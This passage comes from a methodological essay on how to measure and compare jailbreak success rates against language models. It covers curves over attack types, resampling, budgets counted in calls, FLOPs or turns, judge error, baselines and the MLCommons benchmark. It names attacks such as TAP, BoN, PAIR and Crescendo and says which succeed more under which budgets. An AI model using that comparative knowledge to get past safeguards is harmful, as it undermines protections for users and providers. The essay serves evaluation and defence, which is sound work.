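The start of the scale also determines how much the undetected rates matter. If it starts at 1%, true rates compatible with model A's 800 failures at 95% confidence could raise its area from 0.34 to at most 0.39. If it starts at 0.1%, the same failures are compatible with any area from 0.54 to 1.00. If it starts at 3%, just above the detection floor of 2.95%, the failures add nothing to the area, but the area then ignores any difference between a type that succeeds 2% of the time and one that never works.

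The scale has to start at the same point for every model. If one team measures model B from 1% and another measures it from 0.1%, they will publish areas of 0.96 and 1.96 for identical success rates. Dividing each area by the length of its scale still gives different results, 0.48 and 0.65. When the number of attempts varies between models or rows, the safest common start is the highest detection floor among them. An attack type tried only ten times, with no successes, has a floor of 26%. Starting the scale there because of one row would cut off most of model B's curve, so evaluators would do better to try that attack type more times or draw the curve twice, once with the row at zero and once at its floor.

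Antibody researchers also have to choose a limit. *Probabilities of developing HIV-1 bNAb sequence features in uninfected and chronically infected individuals* calculates a score from an area on a log10 scale and assigns undetected values a limit of 100 micrograms per millilitre, which the paper calls arbitrary.

Software defaults can hide the choice. *mb_results*, a function in a software package from the Fred Hutch research centre, draws the curves for antibody data and calculates their areas. On its log10 scale the area starts at a reading of 1, while a separate setting raises low readings to a lower limit, which is 100 by default. If an evaluator enters success rates as successes per thousand and sets the lower limit to 10, which is 1%, the areas come out as 1.34 and 1.96 instead of 0.34 and 0.96. Model B's area is then about 1.5 times model A's instead of 2.8 times, although the models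 have not changed. The difference is still 0.62, which means that model B's geometric mean is about four times model A's. Differences between log-scale areas are therefore meaningful for a given f, but ratios are not.

The function lets a laboratory mark a reading as a non-response, which sets it to the lower limit however high it was. Evaluators could usefully do the same for attack types with no more successes than the judge's false positives would produce.

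### Accuracy against the size of a perturbation

Researchers who study image classifiers have a related curve. An attacker alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and a larger alteration, or perturbation, makes this easier. The robustness–perturbation curve shows the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as

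ρ(ε) = share of images with d > ε

where d is the smallest perturbation that an attack found to cause a mistake. A weak attack misses smaller perturbations that would have worked, so it makes the curve too high.

Each step in this curve is an image, whereas each step in a magnitude–breadth curve is an attack type. This curve is therefore closer to the survival curve for requests, with perturbation size in place of the number of attempts. The two fields still have similar problems. Scionis and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rank classifiers at one value of ε, because the curves can cross. When they varied ε on the CIFAR-10 image set, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under one measure of perturbation size. On the larger ImageNet set, all ten models moved at least two places under another measure.

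To get a ranking that doesn't depend on one ε, they take the best result any defence achieved at each perturbation size and measure how far each model's curve falls short of it over the whole range. This uses much more of the data, but you still have to judge which perturbations matter. On a linear scale, a similar index would tie models A and B, because their curves have equal areas and are therefore equally far in total from any curve that bounds them both.

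Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, raise a different objection, that the area under the image curve depends on the classifier's accuracy without any attack. Suppose one classifier labels 90% of images correctly, and fooling it on those takes an average perturbation of 0.5. The area under its curve is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Another labels 60% correctly, and fooling it on those takes an average perturbation of 0.7, so its area is 0.42. The second classifier has the smaller area even though it is harder to fool, on average, on the images it labels correctly.

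Their own benchmark, AttackBench, avoids this by comparing attacks on the same classifier. It scores each attack by how close its curve comes to the lowest curve obtainable by combining all the attacks. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when the researchers ran it from one software library and 26% from another. A zero in a table of attack types could likewise come from a faulty implementation, and readers could not detect this from any summary of the table.

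The magnitude–breadth curve always starts at 100%, so the objection about accuracy doesn't apply directly. But language models produce some harmful responses without any attack, and those count towards the success rates. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that plain requests about violent crimes drew an unsafe response 1.56% of the time, compared with 20.31% for sexual content. With the attacks added, the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%. A curve for that category would show attack types succeeding roughly one time in six, although on average the attacks made unsafe responses slightly rarer. Evaluators can mark the rate without attack on the horizontal axis so that readers can see how many attack types exceed it.

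### Resampling requests or attack types

A curve from one evaluation would look different with other requests or other attack types. The bootstrap can estimate either kind of variation, but an estimate of one doesn't measure the other.

To resample requests, an evaluator draws 100 requests with replacement from the original 100, recalculates every attack type's success rate on that sample, and replots the curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the heights at each success rate form a band around the original curve. Each sample has to include the same requests for every attack type, because a request that is hard for one type tends to be hard for the others. The band shows how much the curve for these ten types might change with another set of requests of the same kind.

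To resample attack types, the evaluator draws ten rows of the table with replacement and leaves their success rates as they are. This treats the ten types as a random sample from a wider population, and the band shows how the curve might change with another ten from that population. The two methods give very different 95% intervals for the mean success rate, or the area on a linear scale, even though both models have a mean of 10%. The calculation assumes one attempt per type at each of 100 requests:

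| What the evaluator resamples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8.6% to 11.4% | 8.2% to 11.8% |
| Attack types | 0% to 24% | about 8% to 12% |

Model A's second interval is wide because its mean depends on two rows. About 11% of the draws include neither of them, and others include one of them three or four times.

That interval is hard to interpret because evaluators pick attack types by hand, and nobody can say what population the list represents. The MLCommons benchmark left one category of attack out of its results after its developers found a problem with the evaluator, and resampling the remaining rows can't show what that category would have added. Resampling requests and stating that the result applies to the listed types is more defensible. Evaluators can show how much the mean depends on any one row by leaving each out in turn. The mean then runs from 4.4% to 11.1%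 on model A and from 9.4% to 10.8% on model B, though these ranges don't cover untested attacks.

An average over several antibodies, or several models, can stay nearly the same from one test panel to another while the ranking changes. In the hepatitis C study, the seven antibodies had similar average breadth at the middle concentration on two virus panels, 63% on one and 60% on the other. The paper emphasises this agreement. But the antibody HC84.26 neutralised 92% of the first panel, more than any other antibody, and only 67% of the second, where it ranked fourth. The panels contained only 12 and 15 viruses, so chance alone could explain a gap of that size.

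Resampling zeros gives only zeros, so the bootstrap band around model A's curve has no width at low success rates. But the data are consistent with two to four of model A's ten types having true rates above 1%, as the count of successful types showed. Evaluators can draw that range on the curve instead of the bootstrap band, which understates the uncertainty.

The observed curve slopes too gently in the middle because chance makes observed success rates more spread out than the true ones. If ten attack types all had a true rate of 10%, their true curve would drop from 100% to zero in one step, but the curve from 100 attempts each would descend gradually. On model B, chance would account for about 60% of the variation between types. Partial pooling reduces this spread, but by too much when used to draw a curve. Model B's observed rates range from 3% to 15%, and its pooled rates from 7.2% to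 12%. The true spread is probably somewhere between the two.

### The curve in AI evaluations

A single search of AI preprints for the curve's name found no evaluation that uses it, but the search could have missed evaluations published elsewhere or ones that draw the same curve under another name. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests a related plot of requests broken against the number of repeated attempts, which is the discovery curve, alongside separate measures of severity, cost and sensitivity to settings. The paper warns that combining all of these into one indicator can hide what each contributes.

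The closest published figures are those of Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, who summarised 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B. Their summaries are enough to sketch the curve, with variants in place of attack types. It drops immediately from 100% to 58% because only 21 of the 36 variants ever succeeded. It passes 50% at the median success rate, about 2%, and reaches zero at 81%, the rate of the best variant. The area under it is the mean, 15.9%. Like model A's curve, it has a long, low tail.

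Their variant sensitivity measure is the gap between the best and mean success rates, divided by the best. On the plot, it is the share of area above the curve in a rectangle as tall as the whole scale and as wide as the best success rate. It is 0.80 for this attack on Mistral-7B, 0.83 for model A's ten types and 0.33 for model B's. If every variant worked equally well, the area under the curve would fill the rectangle and the measure would be zero.

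The curve doesn't show which requests each variant broke, so readers can't use it to work out union coverage, which they also recommend reporting. Sorting the attack types by success rate also discards their names, so two models can have identical curves even if no attack type works on both. A developer deciding what to repair still needs the original table, with its labelled rows and counts of attempts and successes.

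## When two success rates can be compared

Models A and B faced the same ten attack types, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Published success rates rarely share all these conditions. They often come from different papers, or from rows of one table where some attacks had more attempts or a more lenient judge than others.

### Two conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate, like the share of patients who survive in a clinical trial. It estimates the probability of success for a population of requests, under certain rules about what the attacker may do, and by a certain definition of success. A comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions:

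- *Conceptual coherence*: the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, so that knowing both exactly would settle the question.
- *Measurement validity*: each observed rate is an accurate measurement of its own probability.

The 392 attempts mentioned at the start come from their example of the first condition failing. The paper that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, while an older attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation got 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), and the most promising one went to the judge. GCG got one response per request. A plain request that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 attempts with 98% probability, so the gap is little evidence of which attack is stronger, and more data wouldn't fix that. Chouldechova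 and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. GCG produces 500 candidate prompts per request while it runs, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of those.

They also reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the ASR@49 rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success, and the average rate per attempt doesn't determine the ASR at a larger budget.

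Measurement validity can fail when the test requests aren't clearly harmful. In one large comparison of jailbreaks, between 31% and 52% of the "harmful" requests succeeded without an attack, depending on the model. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

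A comparison can also fail because of the judge, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. If it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 60%. This is a realistic concern because other researchers found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

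### Calls, computation and turns

Giving every attack the same budget removes the most obvious mismatch, but evaluators still have to choose the unit to measure it in. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count target calls, which are responses drawn from the model under attack. Every attack that works through prompts needs them, evaluators can count them exactly, and providers can limit them or suspend accounts that make too many suspicious ones. The researchers retested 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request, and counted refusals and warm-up calls too.

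The ranking depended on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack labelled TAP led the one labelled BoN by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after 100 calls BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The first lead is unlikely to be chance. The second is a difference of nine requests (192 against 183 out of 200), and a paired test could give a p-value from 0.004 to 0.11, depending on how many requests both attacks failed on. TAP also had the lower restricted mean, at 16.2 calls per request against 27.4. TAP is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can make only a few calls, though BoN may do slightly better when many calls are available.

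A count of target calls leaves out the attacker's own work. In a second test, with 20 target calls per request on five models, TAP made almost 50 calls per request to a separate model that writes its prompts, while BoN made none. He and colleagues record these calls separately, and acknowledge that their count also omits response length, the price of access and the work of writing templates by hand.

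In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count computation instead, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes roughly 2NL FLOPs. They add up the FLOPs used by the target, any attacking model and the judge, then plot the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs per request. Their main summary is the number of FLOPs needed to break half the requests.

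Measuring in this unit also changed the ranking of attacks. After ten steps, the attack labelled PAIR had a higher ASR than the one labelled JailBroken on three of the nine models tested with both. But JailBroken reached 50% with less computation on all nine. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, PAIR ended at 97% and JailBroken at 94%. PAIR needed 38.9 trillion operations to reach 50%, compared with 22.8 trillion for JailBroken.

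When an attack never reached 50%, the table gives the computation as infinite. It would be more accurate to write ">" followed by the computation spent, because the result is right-censored.

FLOPs can also make large models look robust merely because each pass through them takes more computation. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half the requests on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version, but each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much, so most of the increase could come from the extra computation per pass. Some of the resistance is real, since GCG's final ASR fell from 99% to 73%. The method also counts the evaluator's judge as part of the attacker's computation, and the published totals don't seem to follow the stated formula. By the paper's figures for the judge's size and reading length, one verdict should take about 29 trillion operations, but the table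 lists a total of 8.2 trillion for JailBroken on the smallest model.

He and colleagues object that the FLOPs of closed models are unknown, and that two attacks with equal FLOPs may make very different numbers of calls. This is a strong objection for attacks on a commercial service, where the provider can see calls and stop them. Someone attacking a downloaded model faces no such limit, so computation is the better measure in that case.

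Attacks that unfold over a conversation need a third kind of budget, which covers turns, retries and fresh starts. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five such attacks on 159 requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, in per cent:

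| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

Crescendo rises from fourth place to first when both controls apply, and FITD falls from third to last. ActorBreaker loses more than half its success rate when the budget shrinks, while FITD loses 69 points when the other two judges have to agree. Crescendo appears to gain five points from a smaller budget, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

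The three-judge rule can bias success rates. If each judge independently missed 10% of real successes, requiring all three to agree would lose 27% of them. The rule may also be unfair to attacks with lenient judges. If an attack stops as soon as its own judge accepts a response, the stricter judges can't score the responses it would have produced next. Counting interactions is an incomplete measure of computation. It ignores the work of any attacking model and counts a late turn the same as an early one, even though the target must process the whole conversation again each turn.

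When two attacks were run with different budgets, evaluators who saved the verdict on every attempt can often recalculate the larger-budget attack's success rate at the smaller budget. Estimating the smaller-budget attack's success rate at the larger budget requires a forecast such as SABER's.

### A discount for slow successes

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* tries to include cost in the score itself. The score for one request is

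max(0, S − 0.2 × (K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of steps after the first, and N is the attack's step limit. A success therefore scores between 0.8 and 1. The average over requests is called ASR-STEP. The paper compares PAIR, which had a limit of 20 steps, with a single-step attack called PAP, whose score is never discounted:

| Model | PAIR, plain ASR | PAIR, ASR-STEP | PAP, both measures |
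|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 60% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

PAIR's discounted score is exactly 0.8 times its plain ASR on all three models, so every success received the maximum penalty, as if it had come at the end of the budget. The paper says that PAIR used all 20 steps in these experiments, although its definition has an attack stop at the first success. The discount therefore adds no information about PAIR, but it still moves PAIR from ahead of PAP to behind it on Vicuna and Mistral. The paper suggests that PAIR's larger discount reflects a higher cost per step, but the formula doesn't include that cost.

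GCG's scores do vary, from 0.84 to 0.85 times its ASR, which implies that its successes came on average between 75% and 90% of the way through its 250 steps. Even here, K is the step at which the attack's internal measure of progress was best, not the step at which it first succeeded.

A deeper problem is that each attack has its own N. A PAIR success at the last of its 20 steps loses 0.2, while a GCG success after 125 of its 250 steps loses only 0.05, despite taking about six times as many steps. Raising an attack's limit also shrinks the penalty for a success at the same step. A common N would fix this, but the 0.2 would still be arbitrary. The ASR and the restricted mean at a shared cap, which He and colleagues report for most of their attacks, show success and speed without that arbitrary constant.

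### One verdict or ten

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) examine the judge's randomness. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, had the judge rule up to ten times on each result, and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". With the judge at a temperature of 0.5, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points, though the attacks' ranking stayed the same. At a temperature of zero, the extra verdicts made no difference because the judge gave the same one each time.

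The largest effect was on Crescendo. With ten verdicts required, its ASR fell from 86% at a judge temperature of zero to 32% at a temperature of one. The paper's introduction presents this 54-point drop as an inflation of the ASR from a single verdict, which is a different quantity and a change in the opposite direction.

The sample size is also in doubt. The confidence intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000 prompts with five runs each, which would give a margin of about ±1.4 points at most. But the main text mentions a set of ten prompts, and the source benchmark has only 100 harmful requests. With ten prompts and five runs each, the margin would be up to about ±13 points, and wider if runs of the same prompt tend to give the same result.

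Monteuuis and colleagues recommend more than five verdicts for an unbiased ASR, but requiring them to be unanimous introduces another bias. A truly harmful response that the judge flags 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row. Repeated attempts have the opposite problem, because one false alarm is enough to count a request as broken. Averaging the verdicts would avoid both problems. Setting the temperature to zero does not make a judge accurate, and it may not make its verdicts repeatable either. When the researchers sent 20 ordinary prompts to two Claude models ten times each at a temperature of zero, the responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

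The choice of judge can matter even more than its settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight attacks on three models. The attack labelled "low-resource languages" ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when an AI judge assessed whether the response was useful to the attacker. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

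### The same number of plain requests

An attack that draws many responses should have to beat plain requests repeated just as often. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends this baseline, with the same generation settings, in addition to the usual baseline of one plain attempt. On Llama 2 7B, none of the 50 plain requests succeeded with one response each, but half did with 100 responses each, according to the AI judge. No attack in the main comparison exceeded a 30% success rate on that model by the same judge.

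None of the attacks had 100 responses, so this doesn't show that they are useless. DeepInception, the attack that reached 30%, had one response per request. Its matched baseline is therefore the single attempt, which scored 0%, so its gain is real. Another attack, labelled "rewriting", generated up to 25 responses per request and also scored 0%, so it can't have beaten any baseline.

On a different model, changing the budgets reversed the order of these two attacks. Under the original settings, rewriting had a 64% success rate and DeepInception had 32%. When each could submit at most five responses, rewriting had 16% and DeepInception had 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the paper doesn't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses. It also doesn't claim statistical significance.

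Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar check on the large comparison with the dubious requests. Repeating the plain requests 50 times at a high temperature gave an ASR of 83% on Llama 2 7B, close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks and well above most of the others. Different judges produced the two figures, and the high temperature favoured the repeated requests. Still, a new attack that can't clearly beat this baseline may owe its success to the number of attempts.

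### The MLCommons benchmark

The designers of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, who include all three authors of *The Great Pretender*, built a baseline into the measure itself. Maple and colleagues chose 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime and hate. They sent the 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then altered by each attack, and applied the same judging criteria throughout. For each model and hazard they report

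resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

Both rates are shares of single responses, so an attack can't widen the gap by making more attempts. Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap needs to be reported with the baseline, because a model that goes from 2% to 20% unsafe has a wider gap than one that goes from 40% to 50%, but is safer under both conditions. The designers chose the requests partly by how several models responded to them, so 11.08% isn't a rate for harmful requests in general.

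Few of the models had a gap near the average. The three with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the five larger models must average about −0.5 points. Three of those five had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless prompts of the same form. The designers therefore advise reading the gap alongside capability tests, since a model that does nothing gives no unsafe responses.

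The sexual content hazard has a negative gap of 2.64 points, based on the rates in the last section. Its baseline of 20.31% is consistent with one plain response per request and model (39 of 192), so the baseline for a single hazard is imprecise. Even if all the responses were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of about three. The true uncertainty is larger because the 192 responses come from only 24 requests. The negative gap is therefore not good evidence that attacks make models safer on this subject.

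Judge errors affect a gap differently from a single rate. If the judge makes errors at the same rates with and without an attack, the false alarms cancel and

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

The measured gap is then too small but has the right sign, if the judge is better than chance. If the error rates differ, the judge can produce a gap where none exists. For example, a model that never gave an unsafe response would show the benchmark's whole gap if the judge wrongly flagged 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to altered ones. The designers found that their AI judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe.

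The paper also leaves out one of the 12 attacks, in a category called Content Framing and Deception, because of a limitation in the evaluator. This suggests that the evaluator doesn't work equally well on every attack. If the missing attack had as many responses as the others, including it could have put the overall unsafe rate anywhere from 17.1% to 25.4%.

The benchmark provides weaker evidence about breadth than about averages. Every attack category had an average unsafe rate above the 11.08% baseline, which would give a breadth of 100%, but the lowest average, 12.0%, exceeds the baseline by less than the baseline's margin of error of about 1.3 points. These averages also combine all eight models, so they can't show how many attack types work on any one model. MLCommons reasonably keeps the exact attacks secret to avoid helping attackers, but this means readers can't check the list for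 near-duplicates. The results are best suited to comparing models on these 11 attacks, and even that requires the judge's error rates to be similar across models.

### The least that a results table should include

Most of the problems above come from missing information that takes up little space. A table of success rates should come with at least the following:

- The number of successes and attempts for each attack type on each model, and the number of requests.
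- The budget cap and its unit. Target calls are a sensible default for a commercial service, with the attacker's other costs listed separately.
- The reason each run stopped, such as a success, the cap, a technical fault or a tester's decision to give up. If a judge's verdict ended the run, the table should identify the judge.
- The judge's rates of false alarms and missed successes, for each model and attack type if possible, with the number of human-labelled responses behind them. The judge's temperature and the number of verdicts per response belong here too.
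- The success rate of plain requests, with one attempt and with as many attempts as the attack had.
- The threshold for breadth, which evaluators should choose before they see the results, and the number of attempts at which the count holds.
- Every attack type tried, including those that never succeeded and those left out of the analysis, with the reason for leaving them out. Category names are enough where more detail would help attackers.
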